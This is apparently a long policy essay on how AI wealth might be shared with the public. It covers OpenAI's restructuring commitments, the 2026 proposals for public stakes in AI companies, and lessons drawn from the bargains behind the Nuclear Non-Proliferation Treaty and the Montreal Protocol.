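Ordinary people could not sue OpenAI for their share of its future profits. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also had authority because OpenAI operated and held charitable assets there. California refused Musk's request for permission to sue on the state's behalf.

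Few people inside the company had a reason to defend the nonprofit's claim. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui says that OpenAI's employees had moved to the for-profit side. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of them supported him, which she attributes to their interest in the for-profit company. He soon returned. OpenAI denies that the employees acted for money, but the episode showed how hard it was for the board to overrule the people it was supposed to control.

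The attorneys general could block the restructuring, and this gave them real leverage. They obtained 20 commitments, most of them about control and safety:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
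- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a new mission for the company.

The company also adopted OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

The attorneys general did not preserve the caps. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) relies on OpenAI's own statement that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Its opening pages also mention jobs and tax revenue for California, and the first commitment it lists is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. Bonta and Jennings answer to voters in two American states, so they had less reason to fight for money that might one day go to people in Nigeria or Bangladesh.

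Critics also doubt that the Foundation will use its new powers independently. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had to add only one more director without a company board seat within a year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Not For Private Gain considers the settlement much better than the original plan, but worries that the warrant rewards fast growth. The Foundation would gain from a tenfold rise in the share price while its committee decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

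Musk continued his own lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original structure, seeking $150 billion, but a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments to them, but those commitments do not limit investors' profits.

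## Proposals to give Americans a share of AI companies

Americans have some leverage over their government, which ordinary people did not have over OpenAI when it removed its profit cap. In 2026 a senator, the president and two of the leading AI companies discussed giving Americans a share of the industry's wealth.

### Why a government might stop needing its citizens

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by its citizens' taxes gains from good schools and reliable courts because they make those citizens more productive. If AI does most of the work, the government's revenue will come from a few companies, and educating people will no longer bring in more than it costs.

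The argument extends the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil runs out and people still have to extract it, while AI keeps improving and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. A state that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone else might also fall behind less generous rivals.

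Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among small children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway escaped the resource curse for a different reason, which is that it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil.

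On that evidence, Americans are better placed than people in most countries. Leicht stresses that American voters still control the government that regulates the labs, and expects technology companies and moderate politicians to offer concessions to prevent harsher measures. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country already supports many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. But most taxpayers expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to keep pensions going. The owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support people without work.

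Drago and Laine also object to governments trying to prevent an AI catastrophe by locking down the labs and centralising the technology. They think this is the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse, and they strongly prefer technical protections against misuse and loss of control. If they are right, citizens would lose leverage under a safety agreement that left AI in a few hands, even if nobody had deliberately postponed questions of fairness.

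### The four proposals

**OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund.** In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas, including a fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the starting capital. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

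Altman had earlier proposed something more specific, an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares to a fund. If a company paid in new shares and issued no others, and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years and about half after 27.

**Senator Sanders's bill.** In June Bernie Sanders released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. Each company would double its number of shares and give the new ones to the Treasury, which would then own 50% of the company. An investor's 10% stake would become 5%. The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including makers of AI chips and robots. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI operations.

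A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from the same party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes that other owners held, so founders could not keep the voting shares and hand over the rest. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

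In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman's OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the aim was for other AI labs to give similar stakes, and the shares might go into "Trump accounts", the new federal investment accounts for children. In *Wind of change*, the commentator betterthanrandom describes a donated stake of 1% to 5% with no votes or board seats, but OpenAI has not confirmed those terms.

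The idea suited President Trump, who had said in June that the public could become "a partner" in the industry. His administration had already taken stakes in more than 20 companies (Cato Institute, 2026), including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. It acquired the Intel stake under an existing law on chip subsidies, but a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) tied its proposals to the unemployment rate, which was then 4.3%. If unemployment reached around 5%, Anthropic would open federal investment accounts to young adults and to workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all adults of working age. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, but Anthropic did not suggest how many shares. It wants to start before job losses are visible because investments take time to grow. At a return of 7% a year, money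 takes about ten years to double, and Anthropic accepts that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon.

Anthropic reserves special taxes on AI for a much worse scenario, in which unemployment has passed its historical peak. It lists levies on AI use and a sovereign wealth fund as candidates, but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Huamani reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, suggested in an essay that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a universal basic income. This sequence is bad for workers because by the time Congress debated these taxes, many workers would have lost their economic leverage and would have to rely on their votes.

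Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. It quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), which listed such funds among nine groups of ideas for further study without necessarily endorsing them.

| | Size of stake | Form | Votes | Recipients | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Not stated | Fund with varied investments | Not stated | Every citizen | Left open |
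| Sanders's bill | 50% | New shares of every class | Public commission | US public | Compulsory tax |
| Altman's offer | 5% | Donated shares | Reportedly none | US households | Voluntary, but probably needs Congress |
| Anthropic's accounts | Not stated | Individual accounts, partly in AI shares | Not stated | US children and exposed workers first | Expansion of a federal programme |

### What each stake would be worth

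OpenAI's valuation in April was $852 billion, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence*. Anthropic's was $965 billion, according to a June headline in Fortune. The next table divides stakes in the two companies among about 340 million US residents.

| Stake | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (one year of Altman's earlier tax) | $63 | $71 | $134 |
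| 5% | $125 | $142 | $267 |
| 50% | $1,253 | $1,419 | $2,672 |

The yearly income from these shares would be much smaller than their value. Sanders's bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year. At that rate, a 5% stake in both companies would provide about $13 a year for each resident, and a 50% stake about $134.

The bill covers many more companies than these two. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* estimates that the whole 50% stake is worth $7 trillion, or about $20,600 per resident. Spending 5% of that in a year would give each resident about $1,030, close to the senator's estimate of $1,000 in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

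That money may be slow to arrive. Sanders expects it to come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares. To pay the public $350 billion on half of their shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, and Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit yet. The LPE Project article proposes letting the fund sell some shares regularly or use them to support government borrowing.

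The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI's fund or Anthropic's accounts because neither company named a percentage. Even a small stake could become valuable if AI transforms the economy. If both companies grew to ten times their 2026 valuations, a 5% stake in each would be worth a total of $2,670 per resident.

### Owning shares instead of waiting for payments

Transferring shares to the public now would be irrevocable. Unlike the returns above OpenAI's profit cap, the shares would not depend on terms that the company could later change.

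Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income. With a basic income, citizens own none of that capital and depend on politicians to keep taxing companies. A sovereign wealth fund still receives dividends if a company moves abroad, and the state can vote as a shareholder. Individual accounts give citizens more control, because the dividends reach them without passing through the state.

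They also imagine giving each citizen some machines and a switch to turn them off. They accept that this sounds "cartoonish" and would be dangerous if done badly. But it would replace the leverage workers now have from being able to strike, because people whose labour nobody needed could still stop production.

A transfer of shares could still lose much of its value in several ways.

**Dilution.** If a company sold new shares equal to a quarter of its existing ones, a 5% public stake would shrink to 4%. The public would not lose money immediately if the buyers paid a fair price, but it would have a smaller claim on later profits. Sanders's bill would prevent this by requiring a company to give the Treasury one share for every new share it issues to anyone else, including its employees. That would make it more expensive to raise money, which AI companies need for computing power. No similar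 protection has been reported in Altman's offer.

Shares in a company are worth little if its models and staff have gone elsewhere. Under the bill, a foreign company that took over an American AI company would still count as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers mostly stayed in the United States and it kept a significant part of its business there. The bill exempts companies that do substantial business in their new home country, which might help a developer with large data centres abroad. The tax would also apply to AI companies founded later, whereas a voluntary deal would cover only the companies that joined it.

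A later Congress could sell the shares or return them to the companies. It could also keep the fund but stop paying people, because the bill only authorises yearly spending and entitles no one to a payment. Taking shares out of millions of personal accounts would probably be harder politically. But Anthropic's proposal would let people draw on their accounts for retraining or moving house, so those who lost their jobs first might have the least left when AI companies became most valuable.

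A state-owned fund also leaves part of the intelligence curse in place. It protects the public from the companies, but the government would get more of its income from AI and need taxpayers less. Norway shows that such a fund can work in a strong democracy. Personal accounts offer better protection in a weak one, as long as the government respects property rights.

### Whether the public has a right to half

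The senator's plan would halve the share of every existing owner, including employees and ordinary investors, without compensation. An owner would understandably call that confiscation. The bill classes the transfer as an excise tax, but opponents could argue in court that it takes private property, for which the US Constitution requires payment.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders replies that the companies took from the public first. They trained their models on books, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. This is a good argument for paying the people who made those things, but it does not explain why the public's share should be 50%. It also supports foreigners' claims as much as Americans', since the training data came from all over the world.

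### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

A government with a financial stake in AI might be reluctant to restrain it. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier agree with the senator's goals but expect a public shareholder to favour weak regulation and rapid adoption. If the public owned part of Nvidia, for example, the fund's managers would share private investors' interest in selling as many chips as possible. Norway's fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and Sanders and Schneier think this has made the Norwegian government less willing to act on the climate but has not made the companies any greener.

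The conflict was already practical in July, when the White House was deciding how soon OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. With a 5% stake, the government would gain $5 billion from any decision that raised OpenAI's value by $100 billion.

Sanders's bill tries to limit the problem by instructing the commission to promote public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition, and by protecting its directors from lawsuits if they put these goals ahead of profit. It also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But voters would share the conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the value of a $7 trillion stake by a tenth, the yearly payment would eventually fall by about $100 per person, and voters would complain to politicians.

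In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht calls the idea of a government stake "horrible". If the government owned shares only in the leading developers, it would want profits to go to them instead of to their customers or smaller competitors. Investing in every company that might benefit from AI would avoid this, but the fund would then resemble the whole stock market. Leicht thinks a higher corporate income tax would achieve the same thing more simply.

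The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a share of profits in every industry, not just AI. Leicht also prefers a general tax to one on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for AI. A token tax would penalise companies that keep their staff and give them AI tools, as well as companies that replace their staff with AI.

Sanders and Schneier would deal with money and control separately. They would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. They would have governments influence companies' behaviour by building public AI models to compete with private ones. Switzerland has built one, Apertus, which is more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable.

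Taxes avoid most of the conflict of interest, but a future Congress can cut them at any time, so they depend on voters keeping their influence. A tax is therefore the better choice for someone who trusts American democracy to survive the loss of most paid work. People who fear the intelligence curse have more reason to want shares, preferably held by citizens themselves, even if that creates some conflict of interest.

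### A cheap way to win over the public

Critics have also questioned the companies' motives. Salvaggio (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI published its April paper while facing pressure over its coming stock-market listing. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% proposal looked like a "political move" to please the administration. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* described the proposal as a way to make everyone depend on AI companies' profits. Futurism objected that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts.

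Giving up a 5% stake would be a good bargain for OpenAI if it prevented something worse. At the April valuation, its shareholders would lose about $43 billion, compared with $426 billion under Sanders's bill. The stake is also much smaller than the 26% that OpenAI's Foundation received in 2025.

The offer could still be worth something to the public. It fits Leicht's prediction that companies will make concessions while voters can still threaten them, though OpenAI had proposed a public fund before Sanders announced his bill. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* urges policymakers to use "the leverage they possess at this moment". If that leverage is as great as Leicht thinks, Congress could reasonably ask for more than 5%.

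### Safety rules, foreigners and the next Congress

None of the four proposals made the public's share conditional on a safety rule, or the reverse. Sanders's bill came closest, because the commission could use its votes to block dangerous projects, but the bill sets no standard for what is dangerous. Anthropic published its economic ideas alongside a proposal to let the government "block or deter" the release of models that risk catastrophe, and Congress could adopt either without the other. The proposals therefore show little about whether bundling the two subjects delays safety agreements, though they do show that politicians and companies can work on both at once.

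People outside the United States would receive nothing directly. Anthropic intends its principles to apply worldwide but designed its policies for Americans. If half of OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to everyone on Earth, each person's share would be worth about $110 at the 2026 valuations.

Other governments could buy shares for their citizens instead, which will become easier if the two companies go ahead with the stock-market listings they were preparing in June. Casey, Rockall and Roy have proposed an "AI Bond" through which Britain would invest in AI and spread the returns across the country. But poor countries have little money to invest, and the American government could restrict foreign ownership.

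Sanders's bill had no number when he released it, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In July the talks about a 5% stake were still very preliminary. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Leicht expected most politicians to avoid the subject until after the November 2026 elections and then to feel they had to act on AI and jobs in 2027.

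## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its promises to non-nuclear states

Supporters of the American plans for sharing AI wealth kept them separate from safety rules. In the 1960s, negotiators combined shared benefits and safety rules in one agreement on nuclear technology. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, most countries would give up nuclear weapons in return for promises of civilian technology and progress on disarmament. Several proposals for an international AI agreement copy the treaty.

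### What each side promised

The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member agrees not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anyone. Article III requires these members, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their civilian nuclear material goes into bombs.

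The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), offers non-nuclear members three things. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article V offers them nuclear explosions for civil engineering, at a price that excludes the cost of research. Article VI commits all members to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

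Non-nuclear members had to keep their side of the bargain from the day they joined, and inspectors could check that they did, but Articles IV and VI set no amounts or deadlines. Non-nuclear members therefore had to act first and trust the nuclear states to act later, a commitment problem like that of a US–China deal on AI.

### Who demanded the promises

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft and presented it in August 1967 with the article on inspections left blank. The draft had a short article on peaceful uses of nuclear energy but mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. American officials worried that this would not be enough. According to declassified documents in Burr (2018), *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, they thought other countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

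American allies also had concerns about the treaty's fairness. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the chief American negotiator in May 1967 that countries would be hard to persuade unless the nuclear powers showed they were willing to disarm. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty "a new Versailles", as Harries (2015) recounts in *Disarmament as Politics*.

On 19 September 1967 Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, turned the complaint into proposed treaty language. Under his proposal, the nuclear powers would have a "duty" to share peaceful nuclear technology. He also wanted them to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards a list of goals, including a ban on nuclear tests and the destruction of all stockpiles. American diplomats disliked the phrase about speed because other members might later use it to accuse the United States of breaking the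 treaty. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, saw little harm in an article on disarmament, since "we will be negotiating here for many years" anyway.

The two powers cut the list, the "duty" and the phrase about speed. In March 1968 they partly reversed this by accepting Swedish wording that added "at an early date" and specified nuclear disarmament. The State Department wrote that its main reason was to win over non-aligned countries.

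Italy made the demand that most resembles benefit sharing. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell nuclear fuel to other countries below market price and put part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. The US arms control agency, ACDA, recorded in its internal history that the US government thought this "too high a price to pay". The Soviets also disliked the proposal.

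| Demand | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A package tying the treaty to specific disarmament measures | India, Sweden | Refused |
| A "duty" to share peaceful technology | Mexico | A commitment to "facilitate" exchange |
| Talks "with all speed and perseverance" towards listed goals | Mexico | Talks "in good faith", with no list |
| Cheap nuclear fuel and a UN development fund | Italy | Refused |
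| A right to leave if disarmament stalled | Italy, Japan, Sweden | Refused, but with regular reviews |
| A limited term | Italy, West Germany | 25 years, then a majority decision |

The nuclear powers refused every demand that would have committed them to a definite amount or deadline. They said that insisting on specific disarmament measures would make a treaty impossible. This argument served their interests, but Castañeda, who was himself asking for concessions, agreed with it. Sweden eventually gave way, but India did not and never joined the treaty.

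Harries thinks it would have been "exceptionally difficult, and perhaps impossible" to get enough countries to sign the treaty without any of these promises. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev also believed that the non-nuclear states would have refused to sign without a pledge to disarm. British negotiators, however, gave Articles IV and VI little attention and worried much more about inspections and NATO's nuclear arrangements.

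The promises hardly delayed the treaty. Mexico proposed them four months before they appeared in the revised draft of January 1968, and the two powers spent much of that time trying to agree on the inspection article, which was still blank in October 1967. This is evidence against the claim that vague distributive terms stall safety agreements, but the more specific Indian and Swedish package might well have stalled the talks.

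### A treaty with a renewal date

The first drafts of the treaty had no time limit. Italy objected, and in July 1967 it suggested that any member should be free to leave after the first review conference if the treaty's purposes were "not being fulfilled". This would have given non-nuclear countries a way to punish a broken promise.

American officials replied that allowing an early exit would encourage cheating in advance. The treaty bans making a bomb, but a country may stockpile plutonium and prepare in other ways. If members could leave after five years, some would get ready to build weapons on the day they left, and their neighbours would feel obliged to do the same. According to ACDA's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967), the Italian diplomat at the meeting said he had never before understood this "eight months pregnant" argument. The renewal date in Moorhouse's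 staged US–China deal creates a similar risk.

Italy tried again that October, when its ambassador, Roberto Caracciolo, told the disarmament committee that a permanent treaty would be an "iron corset" for future generations (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting*, 1967). He proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for any country that did not give notice. The compromise was a single term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. Harries calls this limit a "political pressure valve" because it made the sacrifice of the non-nuclear countries look at least partly conditional.

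The limit gave them less leverage than they might have hoped. Some developing countries later claimed that the treaty would expire in 1995. The American negotiator Thomas Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, and the wording of Article X supports him. It lets the conference extend the treaty indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods", and does not mention ending it. Dissatisfied members could threaten, at most, a short extension. Because the treaty provides for only one such conference, a two-year extension might have meant the treaty ended in 1997.

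Carrying out that threat would also have hurt the countries that made it. Egypt or Indonesia would have been free of an unequal treaty, but so would their neighbours, any of which could then have built a nuclear bomb.

Members also got a review conference every five years. British diplomats told West Germany that these conferences would let non-nuclear countries "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Sweden's negotiator, Alva Myrdal, asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. The treaty has no provision for that case. Sweden tried and failed to make a lack of disarmament an explicit reason for leaving the treaty.

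### The price of permanence

The extension conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. In the two weeks before it, the nuclear powers suddenly became more generous. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, lists several of their moves:

- On 4 April Britain announced that it would retire its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998.
- Two days later Britain and France dropped their demand that a test ban exempt safety tests.
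- On 11 April the UN Security Council strengthened its assurances to countries without nuclear weapons.

The deadline probably explains the timing of these concessions better than their content. The Cold War was over, and the United States was already dismantling up to 2,000 warheads a year. But France and Britain's demand had been an obstacle in the test-ban talks, and they dropped it just when they needed other countries' goodwill.

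More than 100 of the 178 members supported an indefinite extension, so the nuclear powers could have won a vote. But they wanted a decision that nobody opposed, because extending the treaty over the objections of a large minority would have weakened it. This gave the doubters bargaining leverage. South Africa, which had recently given up its own bombs, suggested terms that both sides could accept. Supporters described the resulting package of three decisions and a resolution as "permanence with accountability", a phrase that Selezneva (2025) discusses in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*.

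One decision made the treaty permanent, and another strengthened the reviews. The third, Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament, set out what the nuclear powers should do more specifically than Article VI had. They were to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996, begin talks at once on ending production of material for bombs, and make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab countries wanted it because Israel had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT.

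The nuclear powers met the one firm deadline when the test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force. In *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT, cites the American promise of 1995 as one that his country failed to keep. The talks on bomb material never properly began. In 2010 members agreed to hold a conference on the Middle East in 2012, but it did not take place.

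The 1995 extension of the treaty took effect immediately, so the non-nuclear members could no longer refuse to renew it. Everything else still depended on later action by the nuclear powers. The Acronym Institute (1998) reported that the two sides already disagreed about whether the strengthened reviews could set targets or monitor progress.

A better deal might have kept some of the non-nuclear states' leverage. For instance, the members could have renewed the treaty for 25 years at a time, which Article X arguably allowed. That would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers, but each renewal date would have given countries a reason to prepare for the treaty's end.

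### Technology, with conditions

More than 20 treaty members without nuclear weapons now run nuclear power stations. Most paid commercial prices for them, so they got them more through trade than through aid. The IAEA also gives technical help, much of it for medicine and farming. In the early 2020s its main fund for this, which relies on voluntary contributions, had a target of around €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories. That is roughly €600,000 each, while a single large reactor costs billions.

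The most valuable technology has also become harder to get. Enriching uranium and separating plutonium can supply either a power station or a bomb, and Washington began restricting exports of the equipment even while describing these activities as compatible with the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers tightened their rules further. Burr points out that politics has partly decided which states may do this work. The United States accepted Japan's right to separate plutonium in 1988, while the 2015 agreement with Iran tightly limited similar work in that country. Such limits may be sensible, but they show that the treaty's "inalienable right" guarantees little to a state that depends on others for the technology.

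Article V became what Burr calls "virtually a dead letter". The US government concluded that peaceful nuclear explosives carried the same risks as weapons. A promise to share a technology can lose its value without anyone breaking it, if the technology turns out to be useless or too dangerous to share. Argentina and Brazil had cared enough about peaceful explosions to withhold their support in 1968, because the treaty would not let them build the devices themselves.

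### Fewer warheads and failed reviews

The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty entered into force in 1970, more than 60,000 in 1986, and about 12,000 in 2025, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The total therefore rose by well over half in the first 16 years of the treaty's promise to end the arms race "at an early date". The deep cuts came as the Cold War ended, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, and continued after the treaty's members had given up their power over its renewal. The non-nuclear countries' leverage had little visible effect in either period. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal.

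Lawyers disagree about whether the nuclear powers have broken Article VI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that countries must hold disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, rejects this opinion and argues that the article requires only what its text says, that countries pursue negotiations in good faith. The Marshall Islands sued Britain under the article, but in 2016 the court dismissed the case without deciding whether Britain had broken it.

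Members have agreed on a full final document at only four of their 11 conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The three most recent conferences failed to produce one. In 2015 the United States blocked the document because of a proposed conference on the Middle East, a dispute that arose directly from the 1995 package. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

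The 2026 conference broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that the IAEA inspected. Many other members were worried by the IAEA board's finding that Iran had breached its inspection agreement. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

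These failures are a poor measure of how members feel about the bargain. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. When a conference needs everyone's consent, one government can make it fail even if the rest are satisfied. But non-nuclear members had received the reviews instead of a right to leave, and the reviews have produced no agreed demands on the nuclear powers since 2010.

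### Why countries joined anyway

The treaty began with 43 members. It had 97 by the end of 1975 and 133 by the end of 1985, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019). Today it has about 190. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Membership tripled in the years when the superpowers were breaking the spirit of Article VI most openly, so most countries cannot have been waiting for disarmament before joining.

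Harries's explanation is that, for most countries, an unfair treaty was a much smaller threat than a neighbour with a bomb. This also explains why these countries got so little in return, since the nuclear powers knew that most non-nuclear states would want the treaty anyway.

Defenders of the bargain can point to the limited spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s, many experts thought that 11 more countries and territories could soon build them: Australia, Canada, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and West Germany. Of these, only India and Israel have them now. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also have them.

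The treaty's promises only partly explain why non-nuclear states signed it. West Germany and Japan were seeking American nuclear protection while they demanded disarmament, and that protection had immediate value. The pledge to disarm probably did more to help governments defend the treaty at home than to improve their security. From the day of signing, a government could cite the pledge to tell its voters that second-class status was temporary, whether or not the nuclear states kept it.

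Some of those governments eventually lost patience over disarmament, which helped produce a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined.

India had held out for firmer terms in 1968, although it was already moving towards a bomb and may have wanted an excuse to stay out of the treaty. It tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on sales to countries without full inspections. India thus gained much of the civilian nuclear trade that Article IV had offered to members, while keeping its weapons.

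## The ozone treaty and its fund for developing countries

India stayed out of the NPT in 1968 but did not win the firm commitments it wanted. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. India and China refused to join, and within three years the treaty's members had promised to pay developing countries for complying. The money brought in new members while existing ones agreed to deeper cuts, making this the strongest case of distributive terms enlarging a safety agreement.

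### The gap in the 1987 treaty

The most important of the chemicals were CFCs, cheap and non-toxic gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year got ten extra years to comply.

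Rich countries had caused most of the damage. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that they had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, which works out at about 22 times as much per person as everyone else. But by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Under the limit of 0.3 kg per person, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s. According to one projection, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four obeyed the treaty.

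Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer by themselves, because it would still be damaged if China and India kept buying refrigerators that used CFCs. This gave the two countries leverage without making any threats.

The treaty used trade restrictions to encourage developing countries to join. Members would stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, and would later refuse products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. The treaty also acknowledged that poor countries needed financial help, but did not specify how they would get it. These measures were not enough. DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined by 1989 were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

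### What China and India obtained in London

In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano found from interviews with officials that China's ministries disagreed about the treaty. The ministry in charge of refrigerator factories wanted to join so that the factories could keep exporting. The chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would ruin its new plants, and the planning commission thought that China could not afford the change. They eventually agreed that China should not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

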